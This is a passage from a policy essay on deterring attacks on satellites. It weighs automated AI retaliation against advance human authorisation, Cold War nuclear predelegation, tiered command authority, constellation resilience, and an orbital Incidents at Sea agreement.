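### The Sandia model

The Sandia paper connects these questions to the design of the AI itself. Hayden and colleagues treat the effectiveness of deterrence as the product of four factors:

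- The defender communicates the threat, and the opponent understands it.
- The threat is credible, which here means that it fits the defender's principles and would be rational to carry out.
- The defender is capable of carrying it out, and doing so would hurt the opponent.
- The opponent takes the threat into account when calculating what to do.

Because the factors multiply, a loss in one can cancel a gain in another. Suppose automation raised the second factor from 0.6 to 0.9, but the opponent no longer understood what would trigger a response, so the first factor fell from 0.9 to 0.6. Deterrence would be no stronger than before. The paper assigns no numbers to the factors.

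This definition of credibility conflicts with Schelling's steering-wheel example, in which a driver gains credibility by giving up the ability to avoid a crash, even though crashing would be irrational. The Sandia framework does not count an irrational threat as credible, so an automatic response might meet Schelling's standard but fail Sandia's.

The model has two main feedback loops. In the deterrence loop, each effective response makes the defender more credible, which reduces hostile acts. If the defender feels more threatened or its responses fail, it acquires new capabilities that make later responses more effective. In the escalation loop, outsiders consider a response excessive or cannot understand it, so they doubt its legitimacy, and hostile acts increase.

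A defender that does nothing loses credibility and lets the attacker keep its gain. A weak response leaves deterrence unstable, and an overly harsh one may provoke further attacks. Hayden and colleagues expect a proportionate response to restore mutual deterrence best. Automation could guarantee a response, but making it proportionate also requires estimating how the attacker will see it.

They summarise their expectations for four kinds of AI. Vulnerability means how easily faults or enemies can mislead the system.

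| Performance | Vulnerability | Explainability | Deterrence | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | Falls | Rises |
| Low | High | High | Falls | Falls |
| High | Low | Low | Rises | Rises |
| High | Low | High | Rises | Falls |

The entries are the researchers' qualitative estimates, not measurements. Deterrence rises in both rows where vulnerability is low, and escalation falls in both rows where explainability is high. The table covers only four of the eight possible combinations, and no two rows differ only in performance, so it doesn't isolate the effect of better performance.

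Only the last combination helps on both counts, and in 2020 the researchers judged it technically infeasible. AI performs far better now, but that alone does not make a system hard to deceive or easy to understand.

The paper is also inconsistent about this best case. The table shows deterrence rising, and the accompanying story describes Country B's credibility increasing, but in the story's summary line both deterrence and escalation fall. The summary line is probably a mistake, since the rest of the story matches the table.

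The researchers also listed situations in which such an AI would suggest options for retaliation, such as the sudden loss of an entire constellation, but did not work through any of them. The model is therefore useful for setting out how automation might help or harm deterrence, but it provides no evidence that automated retaliation would deter anyone.

### Experiments on automated threats

The most direct evidence comes from the three survey experiments in *Delegating Destruction*. Participants in the United Kingdom read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance used missiles or strike aircraft against the invading forces. In one version the launch was not automated, while in the other AI would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected such an intervention. In both versions,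 British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order.

| Participants | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy it | Fear of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 12 percentage points higher with automation | Lower: 20 per cent strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9 per cent without automation | More than 13 points higher |
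| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No significant difference, about 39 per cent in both versions | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

Participants in the first experiment read an explicit statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The later two experiments omitted this statement, which made the contrast between the two versions weaker and perhaps more realistic. The members of Parliament read both versions in random order, while each member of the public read only one.

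Automation made the politicians less willing to defy Russia, but it didn't make them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when the threat was automated, and that this uncertainty made backing down more attractive. The politicians may also have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. Nine percentage points of 117 politicians is only about ten or eleven people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

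In the first experiment, both explicit threats were more credible and more effective than a vaguer one that did not expressly mention nuclear use. A government can therefore strengthen a threat by making it clearer, while still leaving the decision to a person.

The experiments apply only partly to space. They support the general idea that automation can make a threat more persuasive, and Schwartz and Horowitz propose testing whether this also holds for conventional weapons. But the experiments used a threat that a human leader would be very reluctant to carry out. Jamming a satellite in response to jamming is far less dangerous, so an opponent may already expect a person to do it, and automation would then add less to the threat's credibility.

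The scenario also left out two of the main difficulties in orbit. Participants learned from a trusted source that the automatic system was on, and its trigger was an open NATO intervention, so they did not have to consider how a machine would treat a satellite that had gone silent for unknown reasons. The participants were also not the officials in Moscow or Beijing whom an American threat would have to deter. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and advise NATO countries not to automate nuclear launch.

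### Whether to reveal the weapons

A threat also depends on what the opponent knows about the weapons behind it. General Whiting called for acknowledged weapons to help "restore credible deterrence" in a speech that Breaking Defense covered under the headline *Should the US demonstrate its space weapons?* (2026). Secretary Meink did not answer that question in his announcement a month later.

The argument for a demonstration is that an opponent may dismiss a weapon it has never seen work. A defender that acknowledges a weapon tells the opponent that it has one, which in the Sandia model mainly improves communication. A demonstration also provides evidence that the weapon works, which in the model strengthens belief in the defender's capability.

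The argument for secrecy is that an opponent who has watched a jammer operate can design a satellite to resist it. A demonstration could also encourage rivals to build similar weapons or, during a crisis, look like preparation for an attack. Demonstrating an anti-satellite missile by destroying a target would create debris and break the American commitment not to conduct such tests, whereas a government could demonstrate jamming on its own satellite without leaving debris. If a weapon relies on a flaw in the enemy's software, demonstrating it may make it useless.

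A successful demonstration would not show whether anyone would order the weapon's use against another country. It also could not prove that a machine would fire without approval, since the owner could change the setting afterwards. Revealing weapons and automating them therefore address different doubts. If the opponent doubts that the United States can jam its satellites, a demonstration may help, and the United States can still require a person to approve the jamming.

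Hayden and colleagues argue that the rules of engagement for AI must be transparent to all nations to avoid escalation. But an enemy could exploit published thresholds. A government could keep the thresholds and the technical details of its weapons secret, while announcing which kinds of attack it will answer and that a person will decide.

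## Ways to keep a person responsible: orders given in advance and more time to decide

In an advance authorisation, a named person decides before an attack that a defined response may follow if defined conditions are met. The person can deliberate without time pressure, and the response can still come within seconds. A government can also leave the decision until the attack and give itself more time to make it, for instance by owning enough satellites to withstand the loss of several. Under either approach, a person must still be responsible for the outcome, and the opponent must still believe the threat of retaliation.

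### What an advance order contains

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive" for machines that will act too fast, too slowly or too far out of contact for a person to follow them. Devitt models it on the advance care directives that patients use to record which treatments they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. A commander prepares the directive in simulation with lawyers, engineers and decision scientists. The simulation slows down an exchange that would last seconds, so that the commander can examine each step, and speeds up a patrol that would last weeks.

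The directive describes the machine and its weaknesses, the conditions in which it may operate, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for each of the machine's functions. Devitt leaves the details to each country and argues only that a justified autonomous weapon should have such a directive, not that any particular weapon is justified.

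For a response in space, the order has to specify six things. The example below uses invented numbers and is for a guardian satellite that protects an early-warning satellite in geostationary orbit.

| Matter to settle | Example |
|---|---|
| Who signs | The general in charge of space operations, by name |
| What triggers the response | Two independent sensors track an object within 40 kilometres that will pass within 1 kilometre in less than ten minutes, and the object turns to follow when the protected satellite moves away |
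| What the order allows | Jamming that object's radio link for up to ten minutes |
| Where and for how long | Only around the protected satellite, for 72 hours |
| How someone cancels it | The general, a superior or the officer on watch sends one command, and the guardian confirms it |
| What happens without contact | The guardian may not start jamming, and it stops any jamming under way |

Devitt expects the commander who signs to know the system intimately. More senior commanders need a summary of its main decision points, and they generally accept ultimate responsibility for using it. A commander's signature, like a patient's consent to treatment, counts only if the person giving it had the relevant facts. If staff hid a jammer's false-alarm rate to get the signature, the commander could not take moral responsibility for the result.

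The trigger should consist of things that sensors can measure. If it were a "hostile approach", the software would have to decide what counts as hostile, which the commander was supposed to decide. Measurements can still mislead. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence when it has detected cardboard cut-outs of wheels.

The hardest matter to settle is what authority a guardian should have when it loses contact with its commanders. If its authority to act lapses, an opponent can disarm it by jamming its command link, but if its authority begins at that point, a broken antenna can arm it. Authority to evade can begin when contact fails, since an unnecessary maneuver seldom does harm, but authority to retaliate should lapse.

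In June 2026 Burak Oktenli called in The Space Review for an "authority architecture" that would build such limits into the whole force. Doctrine would set the thresholds beyond which a satellite may decide for itself and establish who is responsible for its errors. Manufacturers would build in hardware locks from the start, because Oktenli expects retrofitting billion-dollar systems to fail. A lock might, for example, cut power to a jammer unless an officer had sent a new key that week. A physical lock cannot be removed by radio, so it would stay in place even if an intruder rewrote the satellite's software, but the owner could not remove it in an emergency either.

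Oktenli gives no example of a threshold and does not explain how the responsible person would learn what the machine might do. Devitt's simulations are a way to fill that gap. Another article in The Space Review argues that the legal basis for emergency orders should also exist in advance, because once machines are making the decisions, "governance is whatever was specified before the crisis".

An advance order helps make a threat believable because the response follows unless somebody cancels it, whereas without an order, a leader who hesitates does not respond. An opponent who wants restraint therefore has to persuade whoever signed the order to intervene.

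Medicine also gives reason for caution about orders given in advance. Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that advance care directives have not been linked to important outcomes, although they have been of some use, for instance with dementia patients. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few planning conversations are detailed enough to cover the combinations of circumstances that occur. Devitt replies that a machine is easier to plan for than a person, because its owner can limit its functions and it cannot change its mind. This addresses the risk that the machine will disobey, but not the risk that it will face a situation the order did not anticipate. A nurse who sees that a directive does not fit the case can call a doctor, whereas a satellite will carry out an order that no longer makes sense.

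### Advance orders for nuclear weapons

During the Cold War, the United States gave commanders advance orders for far more dangerous weapons. In 1956 President Eisenhower approved instructions that let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against attacking bombers. By late 1959 he had approved broader instructions for the heads of the Atlantic Command, the European Command and the Strategic Air Command, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). These commanders could use nuclear weapons when there was no time or no way to get a decision from the president or a successor.

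The instructions covered most of the six matters. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) lists the triggers, which included missiles launched at the United States from a submarine, a major assault on large American forces abroad and a nuclear attack on the United States itself. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor. Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and objected that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out".

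The instructions also allowed for recalling forces already on their way. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* shows that, if a nuclear attack had occurred, the commander had to warn the crews of manned retaliatory forces that they might have to turn back before reaching their targets. Recall was possible for bombers but not for ballistic missiles. Weapons in space differ in the same way, since an operator can switch off a jammer but cannot undo a collision.

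No commander used the authority, which remained in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961–62 and the Cuban missile crisis. This is only weak evidence that the arrangement was safe, because the attacks the instructions described never came. President Kennedy's aide McGeorge Bundy warned in January 1961 that a subordinate who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war in response to a substantial Russian military action. Two years later, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. McNamara nevertheless recommended updated instructions in 1964, and President Johnson approved them.

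The worst fault was in the orders themselves, which called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. They required this even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and no matter which country was responsible. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes an October 1968 meeting about the orders, by then code-named Furtherance. Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended allowing a limited response against the country responsible, and a non-nuclear response to a conventional attack. The national security adviser, Walt Rostow, said of the old arrangement, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the changes the next day.

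A commander could therefore have followed the instructions exactly and attacked a country that had done nothing. Secrecy may have been one reason nobody corrected this earlier. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and even people who wrote top secret studies on the vulnerability of the command system could not discuss them freely. An order to a satellite could contain a similar fault, such as a rule that specifies the likely culprit before the attack. Reviewers who did not write the order would have a better chance of noticing it, and an expiry date would force somebody to reread the order.

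On paper, the Cold War orders kept people responsible, because a president approved them and a few known commanders held the authority. The orders mainly preserved the ability to retaliate and did less to strengthen the threat of retaliation. Their existence became public only in the early 1980s, so before then they could influence Soviet leaders only if those leaders suspected or discovered them.

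### Reversible actions low, irreversible actions high

Swope's article for CSIS proposes a simpler way to divide authority. Tactical commanders at the lowest possible level could order reversible actions, while irreversible ones would need approval from higher up, possibly the joint force commander, who leads forces from several services. Swope considers a missile more likely than a jammer to escalate the conflict, even though either might end the threat from a hostile satellite.

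In ordinary cases this does well on both tests. A known officer who can see the data gives the order. The officer does not have to wait for Washington, and the CSIS exercise suggests people would be willing to order jamming, so an opponent has reason to believe the threat.

The rule fails for early-warning satellites, because even a reversible attack on one may have irreversible consequences. Suppose an American tactical commander answers Chinese jamming by jamming a Chinese early-warning satellite for ten minutes. The satellite works normally afterwards, but during those ten minutes Chinese officers cannot use it to check for missiles, and a missile from a nearby submarine could complete much of its flight. If the officers conclude that a nuclear attack has begun and launch their own missiles, switching off the jammer will not undo the launch.

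Swope recognises that an opponent could misread an attack on missile warning, but the proposed division depends only on whether the effect is reversible. It could also take the target's function into account:

| Effect | Ordinary satellite | Satellite used for nuclear warning or command |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Tactical commander | Defence secretary |
| Irreversible | Joint force commander | President |

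This version requires the commander to know what the target satellite does, which is often unclear, as with China's TJS satellites. The safest rule is to assume that a satellite has a nuclear role if its function is in doubt. That would send many decisions to higher command, and an opponent could increase the number by hinting that all its satellites have a nuclear role. The delay would matter little for retaliation, which can usually wait. It would matter more for active defence, but a satellite closing in to ram another is unlikely to be an early-warning satellite.

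### One incident in three tiers

A government can combine advance orders with this division of authority. Suppose Country B has several early-warning satellites in geostationary orbit and uses the scheme below.

| Tier | A person's part during the incident | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic evasion | None needed, though the officer on watch can cancel it | The unit commander who signed the conditions |
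| Supervised jamming of the attacker | The officer on watch has 60 seconds to stop it before it starts | The general who signed the order, for its terms; the officer, for letting it proceed |
| Retaliation | The defence minister must order it | The defence minister |

At 14:00 one of Country A's satellites is 40 kilometres from an early-warning satellite belonging to Country B. A's satellite fires its engine and starts closing at 100 metres per second, which would bring it there in 6 minutes and 40 seconds. B's satellite detects the burn and, 30 seconds later, changes its speed by 5 metres per second. By the time A's satellite is due to arrive, B's will be nearly 2 kilometres from where it would have been.

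At 14:02 A's satellite turns to follow. The evasive move has gained distance and also produced evidence that A's satellite is not drifting, because a drifting object would not have turned. B's guardian satellite alerts the officer on watch and begins its countdown. The officer sees both tracks, finds no reason to stop the jamming and lets it start at 14:03. A's controllers can no longer reach their satellite, but it steers itself and keeps coming. Just before 14:07, B loses contact with the early-warning satellite.

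No weapon retaliates automatically. B's other early-warning satellites show no missile launches, so the minister does not have to assume that a nuclear attack is coming. Over the next two days, analysts check the tracks against an ally's telescope data, lawyers set out the options and diplomats ask A for an explanation. The minister demands reparation and gives notice of a countermeasure. When A refuses to discuss the matter, the minister orders forces to jam one of A's military communications satellites until A agrees to discuss it.

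The scheme leaves a person responsible at each tier, but A may expect the third tier to lead only to an endless investigation. B can make the threat more believable by promising that the minister will announce a decision within, say, 14 days. The scheme also needs named deputies, or A could prevent retaliation by killing the minister. The order of succession is easy to get wrong. According to notes from a 1964 briefing, the Furtherance orders passed authority from the president to the vice president and then to the defence secretary. The office of vice president was vacant at the time, and as Burr points out, the next in line to the presidency was the Speaker of the House.

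### Where the tiers fail

The same events could have an innocent explanation. Suppose A's satellite is a repair craft whose engine has fired by mistake. Its collision-avoidance software detects B's satellite ahead and turns the craft, but in the same direction as B's satellite is turning. Under B's order, the turn counts as pursuit. The guardian jams the radio link to prevent a collision, but this stops A's controllers from correcting the course and so causes one.

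This is plausible. In 2021 a Starlink satellite and a OneWeb satellite came dangerously close, and Ormsbee reports that both companies' automated systems had detected the risk. The incident led to an intense debate about how such systems should communicate with each other. B could revise its order to require a second turn before jamming, but that would leave less time to jam, and there would still be some other case that nobody had thought of. If that case arose, an inquiry could ask only whether the general was right to accept the risk.

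An opponent can also learn the triggers by testing them. If B's satellite always dodges at 40 kilometres, A can watch from 41. A can also approach repeatedly to make B waste fuel. A geostationary satellite typically needs speed changes totalling about 50 metres per second a year to hold its position. A dodge that took a change of 5 metres per second, and the same again to return, would use a fifth of that, so five feints would use about a year's fuel. Worse, A could provoke the jamming deliberately and present it as an unprovoked attack.

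B could vary the distance at random within limits the commander has approved, which would make it harder to find a safe place to wait. B could also let the officer act before a threshold is reached or hold back after it. Neither measure helps if people stop paying attention. A general who renews the same order every 72 hours may soon sign it without reading it. Devitt describes the danger of turning serious decisions into "a box ticking ritual", and an order that expires often may make this more likely. It might be better to renew the order less often but require the general to work through a new scenario each time.

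### More satellites to lose

All these orders become less necessary if the owner can afford to wait. The simplest way is to have more satellites than the service needs. If an attacker disables them at a steady rate:

time before the service fails = (satellites in orbit − satellites needed) ÷ satellites lost per day

At a loss rate of five satellites per day, a state that has three satellites and needs two runs out of spares in about five hours. A state that has 300 and needs 200 runs out in 20 days. The second state has time to investigate the early losses before it decides on a response, and a person can remain responsible without signing orders in advance.

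The calculation assumes that the attacker has to disable satellites one by one, but a cyberattack on shared software could disable many at once. A nuclear explosion in space could also make low orbit unusable for up to a year, according to a former Pentagon official cited in *Securing Space Superiority* (Dahlstrand 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research institute.

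Building large constellations has also been slow. The Space Development Agency planned to launch 152 small satellites for communication and missile tracking over ten months, but paused after two launches in 2025. By July 2026, the Space Force had no plans to fund its communications satellites beyond the next batch, according to *Space Force Names 9 New Acquisition Execs* (Albon, 2026).

Replacing lost satellites quickly also gains time. In the Victus Haze mission on 19 June 2026, Rocket Lab launched a satellite into low orbit 16 hours and 42 minutes after the Space Force gave the order. The previous record was 27 hours. The satellite was ready to manoeuvre 37 hours and 36 minutes after launch, or about 54 hours after the order.

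This was a considerable achievement, but the satellite and the rocket were already waiting for the order. The Pentagon had awarded the contracts in 2024 and scheduled the mission for 2025, but problems with another company's rocket helped delay it. The satellite was small and designed for practising close approaches, so the mission did not show that anyone could replace a large early-warning satellite in geostationary orbit in two days. Even one replacement every 54 hours, the Victus Haze pace, would not keep up with an attacker who disabled one satellite a day. Dahlstrand adds that an enemy could strike factories or launch sites, and that the owner might not want to launch a replacement while the weapon that destroyed the original still worked.

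### The objection that resilience does not deter

Dahlstrand argues that resilience, meaning the ability to keep a service going despite an attack, may be necessary but is unlikely to deter attacks by itself. Spreading a service over many satellites makes missiles a poor way to attack it, but may push an opponent towards jamming, lasers or cyberattacks. The United States will depend on a few large, expensive satellites for years, and it cannot decide how well companies and allies protect theirs. An opponent may also misread defensive measures. In 2014, the United States revealed a programme to watch objects in geostationary orbit, and China and Russia saw it as part of American militarisation of space.

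A more basic objection is that China may threaten American satellites mainly to keep the United States out of a regional war. That threat could work even if an attack would fail, as long as American leaders lacked confidence in their satellites. Dahlstrand therefore wants the United States to add counterspace weapons, chiefly non-kinetic and reversible ones, so that it can punish an attacker in space. Bingen (2026) likewise argues in *Space Superiority and the Military Tools to Secure It* that credible military options in space can strengthen deterrence.

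Resilience still gives leaders time, even though the objection is sound within its limits. Dahlstrand agrees that a service which degrades gradually gives leaders time to respond. A jammer kept for retaliation can be just as useful after a two-week investigation, if it survives. Resilience therefore complements punishment, since spare satellites give a person time to decide and the jammer lets that person threaten retaliation. Leaders who trust their satellites are also harder to frighten, which should make their threats more believable.

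Resilience may still weaken the threat of retaliation, because a government that loses one satellite out of 300 may decide that the loss is too small to justify a response. An opponent who expects this could disable one satellite a month. The government could announce that it will treat repeated losses as a single attack, and could direct a named official to review them together. Otherwise, a different officer might review each loss and have good reason not to respond.

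### Links, distances and hotlines

A protected command link keeps the responsible person in contact, so fewer decisions depend on orders given in advance. Dahlstrand lists cyber protection, equipment to resist jamming and air defences around ground stations among the possible defences. A network of relay satellites could also keep a satellite in low orbit in contact almost continuously. Such links make the threat of retaliation more believable, because an opponent can no longer count on blocking the order. Advance orders are still needed, since a determined enemy may cut every link for a time.

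A keep-out distance would give warning of an approach. The distance required is the closing speed multiplied by the time the owner wants:

| Closing speed | Distance for 10 minutes | Distance for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres per second | 6 kilometres | 36 kilometres |
| 100 metres per second | 60 kilometres | 360 kilometres |
| 10 kilometres per second | 6,000 kilometres | 36,000 kilometres |

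Such a zone is practical only against slow approaches, mainly in geostationary orbit. Even there, 360 kilometres is only about half a degree of longitude, and many satellites are closer together than that. In low orbit, closing speeds like the one in the last row make any useful zone impossible. No state can claim the space around its satellite, so other states would have to agree to stay out. A state could announce on its own that it will treat closer approaches as suspicious, but it would then look weak if it ignored them and reckless if it attacked every intruder.

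A hotline might have prevented the collision with the repair craft. If A's controllers had called at 14:01 to say that an engine had fired by mistake, B's officer could have stopped the jamming. A line between heads of government would be too slow for that, so the two satellite control centres would need a direct line. The caller might be lying to gain time, so the satellite should still be free to dodge.

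Leaders can gain time after an attack by negotiating. Dahlstrand notes that the public may not know about an attack in orbit, which could let a leader negotiate privately and back down without humiliation. This reduces the pressure to retaliate, but a private settlement is difficult for outsiders to judge, and a legislature that knows of neither the attack nor the deal cannot hold the leader to account. A confidential report to a legislative committee would partly solve this problem.

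### An Incidents at Sea agreement for orbit

American and Soviet warships often harassed one another in the 1960s and sometimes collided. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It forbids ships to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships, requires notice of dangerous activities and provides for regular meetings between the navies. Ships on surveillance must keep far enough away to avoid a risk of collision, but the agreement sets no fixed distance. Swope, who misdates the agreement to 1976, cites it as an example of reducing the risk of strategic escalation by limiting what lower-level commanders may do on their own.

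A version for orbit could require operators to give notice before approaching another country's satellite, answer calls from its owner and refrain from pointing lasers at it. It would not ban weapons or require anyone to admit having them, so it could be easier to negotiate than a broader code. Dahlstrand reports little progress on norms for space and expects China and Russia to suspect that the United States would use such norms to gain an advantage. King (2026), in *The United States Has Space Weapons*, sees an opportunity for American leaders to shape how states fight in space and to go beyond the existing legal framework.

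An agreement of this kind would leave decisions with people and give inquiries a clearer standard for judging those decisions. It could also make a threat more believable, because a government that has said publicly how it will treat unannounced approaches would find it harder to ignore one. But satellites are harder to monitor than ships. A captain can see a gun turning towards the bridge, whereas telescopes that track an approaching satellite may not show where its laser is pointing.

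Advance notice would help distinguish harmless close approaches from attacks. Suppose operators give notice of 90 per cent of harmless close approaches, while attackers never do. If 1 approach in 1,000 is an attack, an unannounced one has about a 1 per cent chance of being an attack, which justifies calling the satellite's owner but not firing. If 1 in 10 is an attack, the chance rises to 53 per cent. Attackers could respond by giving notice as cover, so operators should have to announce how close they will come and when they will leave, and the other satellite should remain free to dodge if they come closer than announced.
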